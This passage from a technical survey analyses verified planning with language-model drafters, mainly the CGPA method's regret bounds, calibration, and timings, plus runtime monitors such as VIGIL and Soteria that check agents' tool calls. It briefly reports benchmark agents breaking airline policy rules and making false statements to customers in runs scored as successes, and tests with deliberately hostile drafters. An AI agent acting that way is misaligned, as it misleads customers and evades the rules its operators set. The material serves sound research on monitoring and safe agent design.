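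A designer could combine the two methods by accepting a prefix only if a known backup plan starts from its last state. CGPA would then no longer depend on the assumption, although it would probably accept fewer prefixes unless the backup plans were good.

The assumption is reasonable for many batteries. In the case studies of *Economic MPC with an Online Reference Trajectory for Battery Scheduling* (2024), each plan covers 96 to 192 steps, and the battery can cross its whole permitted range of charge in about nine. It can therefore reach any required final charge from any permitted starting charge if at least that many steps remain. With a fixed deadline, only the last couple of hours could contain a dead end of the kind described above. An agent that cancels a flight before finding a seat on another one has no similar assurance that it can still reach its goal.

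### Bounding the extra cost

Regret is the extra cost of CGPA's actions compared with calling the solver at every step. Zhou and colleagues report it as a fraction of the solver's cost, so a regret of 0.05 means that CGPA's actions cost 5% more.

To bound it, they divide an episode into segments. Each accepted prefix is one segment, and each single action by the solver is another. Suppose for now that the estimate is exact. An accepted segment that starts in state sᵢ and ends in sᵢ₊₁ has passed the cost test, and rearranging the test gives

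gᵢ ≤ V(sᵢ) − V(sᵢ₊₁) + τ|V(sᵢ)|.

The segment can therefore cost at most the drop in V it produces, plus an allowance. A solver action costs exactly the drop in V, because V is defined as the cost of letting the solver act.

The following episode continues the example above. The solver acts once after the first two actions, and then the drafter's next prefix runs to the end.

| Segment | Cost | V at start → end | Extra cost | Allowance |
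|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted prefix | 2.5 | 10 → 7.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Solver's action | 1.8 | 7.8 → 6.0 | 0 | none |
| Accepted prefix | 6.2 | 6.0 → 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole episode | 10.5 | 10 → 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

When the segments are added up, every intermediate value of V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(10 − 7.8) + (7.8 − 6.0) + (6.0 − 0) = 10.

Only the first and last values remain, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. V is zero at the end of the horizon, and at the start it equals J_F, the cost of calling the solver at every step. If J is the cost of CGPA's episode, then

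J − J_F ≤ Σ τ|V(sᵢ)|,

where the sum runs over the accepted segments. If the solver's actions during the episode are worse than those V assumes, for example because it plans over a different horizon, the bound grows by the difference.

The argument is closely related to the performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. The lemma compares two policies by adding up how much better or worse each action of one policy is than the action the other would have chosen. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford and proves a version of it by the same kind of cancellation.

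Every accepted segment gets its own allowance, so total regret can exceed 5% even with a tolerance of 0.05. If V falls evenly from 10 to 0 over six accepted segments, the allowances add up to 1.75, or 17.5% of the solver's cost.

Now suppose the estimate may be wrong by up to ε. The test uses V̂ in three places, and the worst case is an error in the unhelpful direction in each of them:

- V̂(sᵢ) may be too high by ε.
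- V̂(sᵢ₊₁) may be too low by ε.
- The allowance τ|V̂(sᵢ)| may be too large by τε.

Each accepted segment can therefore add as much as (2 + τ)ε to the bound from the exact case, regardless of the segment's length. Length doesn't matter because the verifier sums the costs of the actions inside the segment directly and uses the estimate only at the two ends. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, each segment adds at most 0.205. Covering 24 hours in six prefixes of four actions therefore adds at most 1.23, while accepting the 24 actions one at a time could add as much as 4.92.

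Zhou and colleagues compared the bound with the results of 30 battery episodes. The allowances came to 1.6 times the extra cost that the accepted segments caused, so the bound was fairly tight. But this figure leaves out estimation error, and about 7% of the segments exceeded their allowance. With a more cautious test that includes the error, every segment stayed within its allowance, but the bound was 13 times the actual extra cost.

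### Setting the error band

The bound needs a value for ε, and nobody can compute the error of V̂ at a new state without running the solver. Zhou and colleagues estimate ε from past errors with conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to compute an error score for each of n cases that the model didn't train on, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable miss rate. If a new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank in any of the n + 1 positions among theirs, so it exceeds the chosen score with probability at most α, however bad the model is.

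In CGPA, a neural network predicts five percentiles of V, from the 10th to the 90th. The median serves as V̂, and the gap between the outer two is a first guess at the uncertainty. The error score is

|V − V̂| / (90th percentile − 10th percentile).

Zhou and colleagues computed this score at 408 states from runs of the solver. For a 90% band, the recipe uses the 369th smallest score, which was 4.318 for the battery. The band ε(s) is then 4.318 times the gap the network predicts at state s. The band contained the true V at 90.0% of 408 further states from solver runs.

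The multiplier of 4.1 for the 80% band is surprisingly large. If the network's percentiles had been accurate, about half a gap on either side of the median would have covered 80% of cases. The network was badly overconfident, perhaps partly because its training penalized wide gaps. But without that penalty, regret was 1.46 times as high at a similar number of solver calls.

The cautious version of the test adds the band to V̂(next) and subtracts it from V̂(now). In the earlier example, a band of 0.12 at each state would lower the limit from 10.5 to 10.38. The totals for one and two actions would rise to 10.32 and 10.42, so CGPA would execute only one action.

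### Whether the calibration supports the theorem

Zhou and colleagues prove that the regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ when these bands replace ε. The true V must lie within the band at every state where a segment starts or ends. An episode of T steps has up to T + 1 such states, so a miss probability of at most δ/(T + 1) at each state keeps the probability of any miss at or below δ. For a 24-hour episode and 90% confidence, each state can have a miss rate of at most 0.4%, or at least 99.6% coverage.

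The reported bands target 80% and 90% coverage. If an episode had 25 such states and each independently fell outside the 90% band 10% of the time, all 25 would be within the band in only 7% of episodes. The 90% band can still be a useful safety margin, but the theorem provides no guarantee at that level.

The 408 calibration states are just enough for a 99.6% band, which would use the largest of their scores. A band with 95% confidence over the whole episode would require the 409th smallest score, but there are only 408, so the band would have to be infinitely wide. A finite band with 99% confidence over the whole episode would require at least 2,499 states.

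The other problem is that the calibration states come from runs of the solver, while the deployed system also visits states that the drafter led it to. More data from the same source wouldn't fix this. A language model might leave the battery full at noon on days when the solver never would, and the band could be far too narrow in such states yet still have the right coverage on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that the standard method guarantees only average coverage, and that without assumptions about the data no method can usefully guarantee coverage at each state.

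The cost test also uses the estimate V̂ to decide which prefix to execute. A prefix is more likely to pass if V̂ is too low at its end, so accepted prefixes will tend to end in states where V̂ is too optimistic. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in choosing between policies. Picking the boldest policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk is underestimated from the data, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

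Several methods correct for such shifts. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the band by the maximum error that a policy change could add, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar margin. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates a separate band for each region of states. Prinster and colleagues reweight data from a safe policy according to how much more often the new policy would take each action, and limit how far the new policy can differ from the safe one. Their method would be hard to apply to CGPA, because a solver that always chooses the same action in a given state provides no data on the alternatives. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) addresses the harder case of a policy that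 keeps changing in response to the data it collects.

The simplest remedy for CGPA would be to calibrate on states that the deployed system reaches, running the solver from each one overnight to find the true V. A wider band would change which prefixes the system accepts and therefore which states it visits, so the designer might have to repeat the calibration a few times. Until someone does this, the regret guarantee is weaker than the safety guarantee, which doesn't depend on calibration.

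### What happened on the battery

Zhou and colleagues' main test used household electricity data and episodes of 24 hourly steps. They tried six frozen language models as the drafter, which proposed four actions at a time. Each model got the same prompt, which gave the battery's state, its limits and a forecast of demand, solar power and prices. The table compares executing the drafts directly with executing them through CGPA, over 50 episodes per model with τ = 0.08.

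| Model | Episodes with a violation, direct → CGPA | Regret, direct → CGPA | Solver calls avoided with CGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 0.421 → 0.068 | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% → 0% | 0.353 → 0.061 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 0.349 → 0.032 | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% → 0% | 0.362 → 0.094 | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% → 0% | 200.0 → 0.020 | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% → 0% | 20.38 → 0.032 | 66.7% |

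Four of the models drafted feasible schedules that cost 35–42% more than the solver's, and CGPA reduced the extra cost to 3–9%. The other two broke a limit in nearly every episode, and these violations account for most of their direct regret. CGPA prevented all of them. Gemma-4-E4B, the worst drafter, had the lowest regret in the table with CGPA, probably because the solver had to act more often. CGPA also blocked every violation by deliberately hostile drafters, but this led to more solver calls or higher costs.

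The absence of violations confirms that the program behaves as proved, so the costs are more informative. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 episodes with a simple forecast-based drafter and τ = 0.04 to measure the effect of the cost test.

| Version | Mean regret | 95th percentile of regret | Solver calls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility check only | 0.4450 | 0.5817 | 100% |
| With the cost test | 0.0063 | 0.0953 | 60.4% |
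| With the cautious cost test | 0.0002 | 0.0465 | 37.2% |

None of the versions broke a limit, but without the cost test the schedules were on average 44.5% more expensive than the solver's. The test reduced this to 0.6%, and its cautious version brought the average so close to the solver's that the difference could easily be chance. Even with the ordinary test, though, one episode in 20 cost at least 9.5% more than with the solver's schedule.

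In a separate set of runs, raising the tolerance τ from 0.04 to 0.12 increased the typical regret from 0.6% to 3.2% and the share of solver calls avoided from 60% to 69%. Raising τ again to 0.20 avoided 83% of the calls but increased regret to 20.7%. Anyone using the method would have to find the tolerance above which regret rises sharply for their own problem.

Better drafts avoid more solver calls. When Zhou and colleagues mixed the solver's actions with random feasible ones, the share of calls avoided rose from 24% with only random actions to 90% with only the solver's, while regret fell from 3.1% to 0.2%. Among the six language models, parameter count had almost no effect on the calls avoided.

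They also compared CGPA with the older whole-plan method of Hose and colleagues, using the same neural network as the drafter for both. Accepting or rejecting whole plans gave a regret of 2.3%, and CGPA with τ = 0.04 gave 0.8%. But the whole-plan method never called the solver, while CGPA made 13% of the usual calls. When a higher tolerance reduced this to 2%, CGPA's regret rose to 3.0%, higher than the whole-plan method's. Prefix acceptance therefore has an advantage when there is time for some solver calls, but these results favour the whole-plan method when there is time for almost none.

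Another test added errors of up to 20% of the state's range to the verifier's predictions. No violations occurred, and the share of solver calls avoided fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. The lack of violations may be weak evidence that the method tolerates verifier errors. If the drafts came from the forecast-based drafter, which broke no limits even without the cost test, there were no violations for a faulty verifier to miss.

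On a larger problem, choosing which power stations to run over 48 time steps, regret was 1.5% with a drafter that kept the current stations running and 2.1% with Qwen3-8B. CGPA again broke no constraints and also saved time, but the worst episode with Qwen3-8B cost 15.5% more than with the solver alone.

### How the system can beat its own solver

Regret can be negative because it is measured against a solver that is not optimal. A solver that replans at every step finds the best plan for its forecast over its planning period, then carries out only the first action. If yesterday's prices peaked at 6 p.m. and the forecast repeats them, the solver may save the battery's charge until 6 p.m. on a day when the peak comes at 5. A draft that sells at 5 would cost less than the solver's plan, and the cost test would give no reason to reject it.

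Other work on batteries has the same kind of imperfect reference. In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026), one controller assumes that each day's demand and solar output will equal the previous day's. Forecast errors cause most of the difference between its schedule and the optimal one with full information. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) also measures regret against a controller that replans at every step. That controller uses a simplified formula for battery wear, so its cost isn't the true minimum either.

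Zhou and colleagues trained a drafter on one season and tested it on 18 days from a different part of the year. They repeated the training five times and compared the drafter with the forecast-based one on the same days, with τ = 0.12.

| Drafter | Solver calls avoided | Mean regret | Days cheaper than the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-based | 57.4% | −0.082 | 12 of 18 |
| Learned | 76.2% | −0.137 | 15 of 18 |

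With the learned drafter, CGPA spent 13.7% less than the solver on average and broke no limits in 90 runs. Zhou and colleagues attribute the savings to committing to several actions at once, which avoids the solver's short-sighted replanning. On days like those in the training data, CGPA beat the solver only half the time. Even the simple drafter beat the solver on most of the unfamiliar days, so much of the gain probably comes from the solver's poor results on those days. The test doesn't show how far CGPA or the solver was from the cheapest possible schedule, and 18 days is a small sample.

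### Speculative decoding

CGPA takes its basic pattern from speculative decoding, a way of making language models faster. A large model normally generates one token at a time, with a full run for each. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one run that takes about as long as generating a single token. This made text generation two to three times as fast. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) report a similar gain for a model with 70 billion parameters in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

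If the small model gives a token x probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the large model accepts the token with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

After a rejection, the large model draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave too little probability, in proportion to p(x) − q(x). Suppose the small model writes "charge" 80% of the time and "discharge" 20%, while the large model's probabilities are 60% and 40%. The large model accepts "charge" three times in four, which gives 60%. It always accepts "discharge", which gives 20%, and replaces the rejected 20% with "discharge", for a total of 40%. These are exactly the probabilities the large model would produce if it wrote the text alone.

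This exactness and CGPA's safety guarantee both hold for any drafter, but they guarantee different things. Speculative decoding reproduces the large model's mistakes, such as proposing to overfill the battery, with the same probability that the large model would make them. CGPA blocks infeasible actions, but it can accept a plan with a low enough cost even if the solver would never have made that plan.

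Speculative decoding runs the large model on every draft, and each run produces at least one new token. CGPA doesn't run the solver when it accepts a prefix, so it has to rely on a calibrated estimate of what the solver would have spent. Speculative decoding needs no calibration because it has the large model's exact probabilities.

Some newer versions of speculative decoding relax the acceptance test to gain speed, much as CGPA does with its tolerance. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) examines versions that accept any drafted token to which the large model assigns a reasonably high probability. One of them lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on school mathematics and 6.7 on competition problems. CGPA's tolerance differs in that it never relaxes the feasibility check and limits the extra cost of the plan. But a tolerance that worsens plans only slightly for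 a household battery could still worsen them much more on a harder problem.

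## How much time drafting, checking and solving take

Avoiding solver calls is useful only if it saves time. In the timings published so far, checking a finished draft is almost never the slow part, although a common objection to verification is that it adds time. Usually either the solver or the language model takes most of the time, and drafting helps only when it's the solver.

### A slow solver

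Zhou and colleagues timed each part of CGPA on their power-station problem, once with Qwen3-8B as the drafter and once with a simple rule that keeps the current stations running. The table gives the average times per decision.

| Component | Qwen3-8B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 234 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Checking feasibility | 0.27 ms | 0.43 ms |
| Estimating the remaining cost | 3 ms | 4 ms |
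| Solver | 11.4 s | 27.8 s |

With Qwen3-8B, the solver took 98% of the time and the language model took nearly all the rest. The feasibility check took about 1/40,000 of the time, so removing it would make no noticeable difference. The solver's average time differs between the columns, probably because the two drafters left it with different situations to solve.

The next table compares several methods over 50 episodes. A speedup of 2× means that a method took half as long as calling the solver at every step.

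| Method | Speedup |
|---|---|
| CGPA with Qwen3-8B, mean over episodes | 2.96× |
| CGPA with Qwen3-8B, total time | 2.02× |
| CGPA with the simple rule | 1.79× |
| Event-triggered replanning, 24-step window | 1.07× |
| Event-triggered replanning, 48-step window | 0.84× |
| Warm-starting the solver | 0.91× |

Event-triggered replanning follows an existing plan until events depart from it, then calls the solver again. Warm-starting gives the draft to the solver as a starting point, so the draft doesn't have to be trusted. However, the solver still has to do a full run at every step, and the system ended up slower than with no draft.

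The first two rows describe the same runs. Zhou and colleagues got 2.96× by computing a speedup for each episode and averaging the results, which gives a lot of weight to a few episodes with very large speedups. For example, if CGPA cuts one episode from 100 seconds to 20 and another from 1,000 seconds to 625, the speedups are 5× and 1.6×, which average 3.3×. But the total time falls only from 1,100 seconds to 645, a speedup of 1.7×. The speedup in total time, which was 2.02×, is the better figure for estimating the cost of computing time. Every episode had a speedup of at least 1.51×.

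The two drafters also ran with different cost tolerances, 0.15 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for the simple rule, so comparing them needs care. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with equal tolerances and found these speedups in total time.

| Tolerance | Simple rule | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.79× | 1.85× |
| 0.08 | 1.78× | 2.03× |
| 0.15 | 1.79× | 2.02× |

At every tolerance, the total time was only 3–12% shorter with the language model than with the simple rule. Most of the speedup came from executing several actions without the solver, which a very simple drafter can also allow.

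Power companies usually schedule in steps of an hour or half an hour, so a solver that takes 11 seconds is fast enough for them. The speedup matters more to someone who wants to simulate thousands of possible days.

### Why avoiding calls saves less time than it seems

With Qwen3-8B, CGPA avoided 64.3% of the solver calls. If every call took equally long and everything else were free, the speedup would be

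1 / (1 − 0.643) = 2.8.

The actual speedup in total time was 2.02×. The same calculation gives 2.7× for the simple rule, but the actual speedup was 1.79×. It gives 3.1× on a second problem with 100 generators, but the actual speedup was 2.09×.

Drafting took too little time to explain these gaps, so the assumption that all calls take equally long must be wrong. With Qwen3-8B, the remaining calls took about 1.4 times as long as the average call in the original system, and with the simple rule they took about 1.5 times as long. One possible reason is that calls late in an episode have fewer steps left to plan, which would make them quicker, so avoiding them would save less time.

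The same thing happens with other kinds of calls. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents working in a computer terminal waited for their tools. The 17% of calls that lasted at least a second accounted for 97% of the waiting time. A system that avoided all the other calls could report 83% fewer calls but would save only 3% of the waiting time.

When the solver is fast, overheads also matter. On the household battery, CGPA with a forecast-based drafter avoided 60.4% of the calls but was only 1.63× as fast as the solver alone. When Zhou and colleagues added an artificial delay of 50 milliseconds to every solver call, the speedup rose to 2.61×, and with 200 milliseconds it reached 2.67×. With a slower solver, overheads take up a smaller share of the total time, so the speedup approaches a limit that depends on the share of calls avoided.

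### The break-even point

The condition for saving time given earlier also sets a minimum solving time. If D is the time to draft and check and p is the share of calls avoided, each solver call must take longer than

D/p.

For Qwen3-8B on the power stations, D is 234 + 0.27 + 3 ≈ 238 milliseconds and p is 0.643, so drafting saves time if the solver takes more than about 0.37 seconds per call. The solver took about 30 times that long, so drafting would have saved time even with a much slower language model.

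This calculation assumes one draft per step and solver calls of equal length. The first assumption is too pessimistic for CGPA, because one draft can cover several steps. Over the 50 episodes, Qwen3-8B had 316 prefixes accepted, covering 1,543 of the 2,400 steps, and the solver acted in the other 857. If each prefix and each solver action followed one draft, there were 1,173 drafts, which took about 279 seconds in total and avoided 1,543 solver calls. This lowers the break-even point to 0.18 seconds per call.

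The second assumption is too optimistic. CGPA avoided 64.3% of the calls but saved only a little over half of the solver's time, because the avoided calls were shorter than average. With one draft per step, this raises the break-even point to about 0.46 seconds. The exact figure depends on the problem, but drafting with a language model this fast saves time only if the solver takes at least a few tenths of a second.

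Using a language model to draft the household battery's schedule would slow the system down. The speedups with and without the artificial delays imply that the original solver took only about 2 milliseconds per call. Even if Qwen3-8B drafted ten times as fast for the battery as for the power stations, each draft would take longer than solving the problem. A language model may still be useful for understanding what the battery's owner wants. The simple rule for the power stations would save time only if the solver took more than 7 milliseconds.

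Bad drafts also add proportionally less time when the solver is slow. In one test, Zhou and colleagues used a hostile drafter, designed with full knowledge of how CGPA works to break as many constraints as possible. CGPA rejected every draft and called the solver at every step. If each of those drafts took as long as Qwen3-8B's, they would add about 2% to the solver's time on the power stations, but would make the system more than 100 times slower on the battery.

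### When the language model is the slow part

For agents that use software tools, the trusted program often has much less to do. It only decides whether one call is allowed, while a language model interprets the rules, plans the task or chooses the call.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tools. A skill's instructions might say that the agent must validate a file before passing it on. VIGIL turns the agent's calls into a list of events, uses a language model to translate the written rules into formal ones, and checks the events against them with an SMT solver.

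| Stage | Average time per run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning calls into events | 0.06 s | 1.4% |
| Translating the rules | 4.05 s | 92.5% |
| SMT check | 0.27 s | 6.2% |
| Total | 4.38 s | 100% |

The solver takes about a quarter of a second in a run of more than four seconds, so measuring only the total would make formal checking seem much slower than it is. Li and colleagues suggest saving the translated rules and reusing them, which would leave about a third of a second per run.

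The VIGIL paper considers even the full 4.38 seconds acceptable, because a typical command from a coding agent takes 4–6 seconds and a task takes several minutes. That's reasonable if the translation happens once. But VIGIL writes the formal rules in terms of the tools and values that have appeared in the run so far, so new ones may require a new translation. If it translated the rules again before each of 20 calls, the translations alone would take 81 seconds.

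*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verifies an agent's plan before the agent acts, then checks each call the agent makes. The paper reports timings for airline customer service. The planner writes and verifies the plan, and the executor carries it out. The table shows how many seconds each took per turn of the conversation.

| Model | Planner, median | Planner, 99th percentile | Executor, median | Executor, 99th percentile |
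|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.53 | 7.95 | 0.93 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 4.67 | 0.87 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.83 | 7.02 | 0.62 | 1.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.67 | 7.84 | 1.56 | 2.34 |

Planning adds between half a second and three seconds to most turns, which a customer typing in a chat window may not notice. In the slowest 1% of turns, it adds at least 5–8 seconds. With GPT-5.4-mini, the 99th percentile is 15 times the median, so the median greatly understates the longest delays.

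The checks on individual calls take very little time because Soteria doesn't run a solver for them. It looks through the record of earlier calls for the ones that each rule requires, such as a check that the passenger hasn't already flown. The median step took about 1 second with these checks and 2.5 seconds without them. He et al. explain that blocking a bad call early saves the agent from recovering from it later. Steps may also be faster partly because the tool never runs when a call is blocked. A blocked call can add steps, so the saving for a whole task may be smaller than the saving per step.

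A car has much less time to decide than a customer service agent. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, use the example of a controller that acts 20 times a second and so has 50 milliseconds for each decision. One of the methods they tested, a PDDL planner, took 4.95 milliseconds per step on a simulated highway, about a tenth of the time available. It spent 3.71 of those milliseconds filling in every precondition again with the current positions and speeds, which a better implementation could partly avoid. A symbolic planner is therefore easily fast enough for a car on a problem this small, with only five possible actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down.

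When Cui and colleagues' system needed a new driving rule, getting one took 1.59 seconds, and the language model accounted for most of that time. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 44 metres in 1.59 seconds.

### Doing the slow work earlier

A slow model can still help a fast system if it does its work before the system needs the result. For the shields described earlier, the solver computes the safe actions in advance. In REINS, the language model writes rules before the car drives, such as when to slow down behind another vehicle, and the system stores them in a database. At each step, the system retrieves two or three rules that fit the situation and predicts what would happen if the car followed them. This took 1.9–4.6 milliseconds on average, depending on the road type.

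If no stored rule fits, the system requests a new one from the language model in the background while the car takes a fallback action, which the system can find and check in 2.6 milliseconds. If the new rule passes its checks, the system adds it to the database. In a test of 1,000 simulated highway episodes, the share of steps that needed the language model fell from 70% in the first quarter to 12.8% in the last.

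The fallback still matters after long use, since about one step in eight had no suitable rule. REINS is fast, but it doesn't guarantee safety. It predicts traffic with a learned model, and the car collided in 5.7–9.5% of episodes in deliberately difficult traffic, about half the rate of the best competing method. A sound verifier would need a prediction that covers everything the other drivers might do.

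Another way to gain time is to ask the model for a decision that stays useful for several seconds. In *Steins; Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) have a language model choose among several simulated futures, such as staying in lane while the car ahead brakes. The chosen future becomes a forecast with an expiry time, a fallback action and conditions that a program can check. For example, the forecast might be valid only while the gap ahead is at least 12 metres. If the forecast expires or a condition fails, the car takes the fallback action and the system requests a new forecast.

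Qiu and Schotten measure the benefit as an effective lag,

effective lag = time for the model's calls − forecast horizon.

The table gives their results with GPT-5.4 mini. The second column comes from rearranging the formula.

| Forecast horizon | Time for the model's calls | Effective lag | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.07 s | +3.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
| 2 s | 3.97 s | +1.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
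| 4 s | 3.99 s | −0.01 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | 4.02 s | −3.98 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | 4.21 s | −7.79 s | 50.0 km/h |

The model took about four seconds to answer throughout. The effective lag falls because the formula subtracts a longer horizon, and it reaches zero when a forecast lasts just long enough for the next one to arrive. Even then, the system must request each forecast as soon as it receives the previous one, so the scene behind each forecast is about four seconds old when the forecast arrives.

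Longer forecasts also made the car drive more slowly, especially at 12 seconds. There were no collisions at any horizon, but each row covers only ten short runs, and GPT-5.4 mini also avoided collisions when it chose every action directly. The test was too easy to show whether old forecasts are dangerous. Buffering can't make up for the delay of a very slow model, since DeepSeek-v4-flash still had an effective lag of 51 seconds with a three-second horizon.

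CGPA can gain time in a similar way. If it accepts four hours of battery actions at once, the drafter and the solver have up to four hours to prepare the next actions.

### Guessing the next action

An agent usually waits for one call to finish before it starts the next. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses this time to work ahead. While a slow model or tool produces its answer, a faster model predicts that answer, and the system starts the call that would follow. If the prediction is right, the next call is already under way. Otherwise, the system discards the result and continues as usual.

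For example, while a customer is explaining a problem with an order, the system can guess that they want to return it and look up whether the order is eligible. Ye and colleagues tested the method on chess, online shopping and web searches. The guesses were right up to 55% of the time, and the method reduced waiting by up to 20%.

They also work out how much time it could save at best. Suppose a guess leads to the right next call with probability p, and arrives before the real answer with probability q. If the times follow exponential distributions, the share of time saved over a long task is

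q × p / (1 + p).

With p = 0.55 and instant guesses, the saving is 35%. If the guesser is three times as fast as the real call, q is 0.75 and the saving falls to 27%. Even perfect, instant guesses would save only 50%, because this version of the method doesn't guess again while waiting for a call it started early, so at most every second call can overlap with the one before it.

More guesses at each step raise the chance that at least one is right. If each guess independently has a 30% chance of being right, three guesses raise that chance to 66%. But they also require up to three extra calls, and the system will discard most of the results.

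Like speculative decoding, this method still runs the slow component every time, so it reduces waiting but not computation. Calls started early are real, so they must have no lasting effects or be reversible. For example, the system can safely look up a refund policy early, but not issue the refund. If an early call could break a hard constraint, the verifier has to check it before it starts, not after the guess is confirmed.

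The method did less well in Chen and colleagues' tests with terminal tools, where it saved almost no time in most settings. Starting a guessed tool call early saves at most the time the model takes to write the action, which is often much shorter than the call itself. Guessing several actions ahead would let calls start earlier, but the chance of getting the whole sequence right fell from 20.9% for one action to 2.4% for three.

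AOSpec, their own system, tries to hide the wait for the slowest calls rather than cover as many calls as possible. It picks a slow action that the agent is likely to choose and runs it early in a separate copy of the computer's files. It keeps the result only if the agent later chooses exactly that action and the original files haven't changed. The actions in between don't have to match a prediction. While a tool is running, AOSpec also guesses its output so that the agent can start working on the next step. It discards that work unless the real output is identical to the guess.

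Chen and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs at different model speeds. AOSpec saved 11.8% of the total time when the model took 20 milliseconds per token, and 32.5% when it took 1 millisecond. The savings grow because tools take up a larger share of the total time when the model is faster. If language models keep getting faster, slow solvers will probably cause a larger share of the delay in planning systems too.

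AOSpec shortened the longest runs most. At 10 milliseconds per token, the median run time fell from 229 seconds to 204, while the 99th percentile fell from 7,780 seconds to 4,449. These gains were measured in replays, so live agents might behave differently. AOSpec also can't be used for actions whose effects it can't isolate, such as sending an email.

### What to do at a deadline

Average times are a poor guide when there is a deadline. Bylander's result means that nobody can promise a short solving time for every planning problem, and even on one type of problem the time can vary greatly. Researchers usually set a time limit, such as the 30 minutes that Hao, Zhang and colleagues allowed their SMT travel planner. That would be too long for someone rebooking a flight at the airport, though someone planning next month's holiday might accept it.

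Drafting can shorten the average time but lengthen the worst case. If the verifier rejects the draft, the system has spent time on drafting and checking before the solver starts. When a deadline is tight, the designer can run the solver and the drafter at the same time and stop the solver if the draft passes. A rejected draft then causes almost no delay, but the system uses more computing power.

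Time limits on individual checks can also add up to a long wait. Soteria allows 10 seconds to verify each state of a plan, and in one test its typical plan had eight states. If every check took the full 10 seconds, one attempt would take 80 seconds, and using all eight allowed retries would bring the total to more than ten minutes. The measured delays were far shorter, but a designer who needs a firm deadline has to limit the time for the whole process, not just for each part.

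When time runs out, the system needs an action that doesn't depend on the solver finishing. There are several ways to have one ready:

- An integer-programming solver often finds a feasible plan long before it proves that the plan is the cheapest. The system can stop it early, check the best plan so far and use that.
- The system can follow the rest of the last certified plan, as in the methods of Wabersich and Zeilinger and of Hose and colleagues. This works only if nothing unexpected has happened since then.
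- It can take a safe action from a table or a simple controller, such as braking.

The last two have to be in place before the deadline. As a last resort, when no stored rule fits a step and the new rule fails its checks, REINS alerts a person and takes the action with the longest predicted time to a collision. That action may be the best available, but choosing it doesn't certify that the car can avoid a collision.

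An agent that handles refunds can usually do nothing rather than make a call, so the system should treat a call as rejected until the verifier has finished checking it, because the call may still be unsafe. Soteria is less strict with plans. If it can't fully verify a plan within its retries, it starts with the best partly verified one and relies on the check before each call to block violations. This keeps the agent within the rules, but it may be unable to finish the task after starting it.

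Waiting can also cause problems for such an agent. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a passenger may cancel a booking only within 24 hours of making it. If the passenger asks to cancel two minutes before the deadline and the verifier takes three minutes, the deadline passes before the check finishes. The verifier therefore has to check the rule against the time when the call will run, and the system has to leave enough time for both the check and the call.

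## Whether guaranteed feasibility lowers task success

Suppose a checker blocks an airline's agent from cancelling a ticket against the rules. The block may leave the agent stuck. It may also save the task, because the agent should have refused the request and a cancelled booking is hard to restore. Researchers have found both effects, and the balance between them depends partly on how they count success.

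### Raw and violation-free success

Raw completion is the share of tasks whose final result the benchmark accepts, regardless of how the agent reached it. Violation-free success is the share of tasks in which the result is accepted and the agent also broke no rule.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three models on τ-bench and found violations in 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models. Some violations were false statements to the customer, which a check on tool calls can't catch.

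The size of the gap also depends on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one violation in 48 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with perfect scores. But in most of the violations across the model's runs, it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol without necessarily affecting the result.

Correctly blocking a forbidden action can't lower violation-free success, because a run that included the action would have counted as a failure anyway. It can lower raw completion, so raw completion is the better test of whether enforcement hinders an agent.

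### How Soteria checks a plan

He and colleagues designed Soteria to avoid leaving agents stuck. Before the agent calls any tool, a language model drafts its plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose states are stages of the procedure and whose transitions each lead to the next stage, usually by calling a tool. A guard is a condition that must hold for the agent to take a transition.

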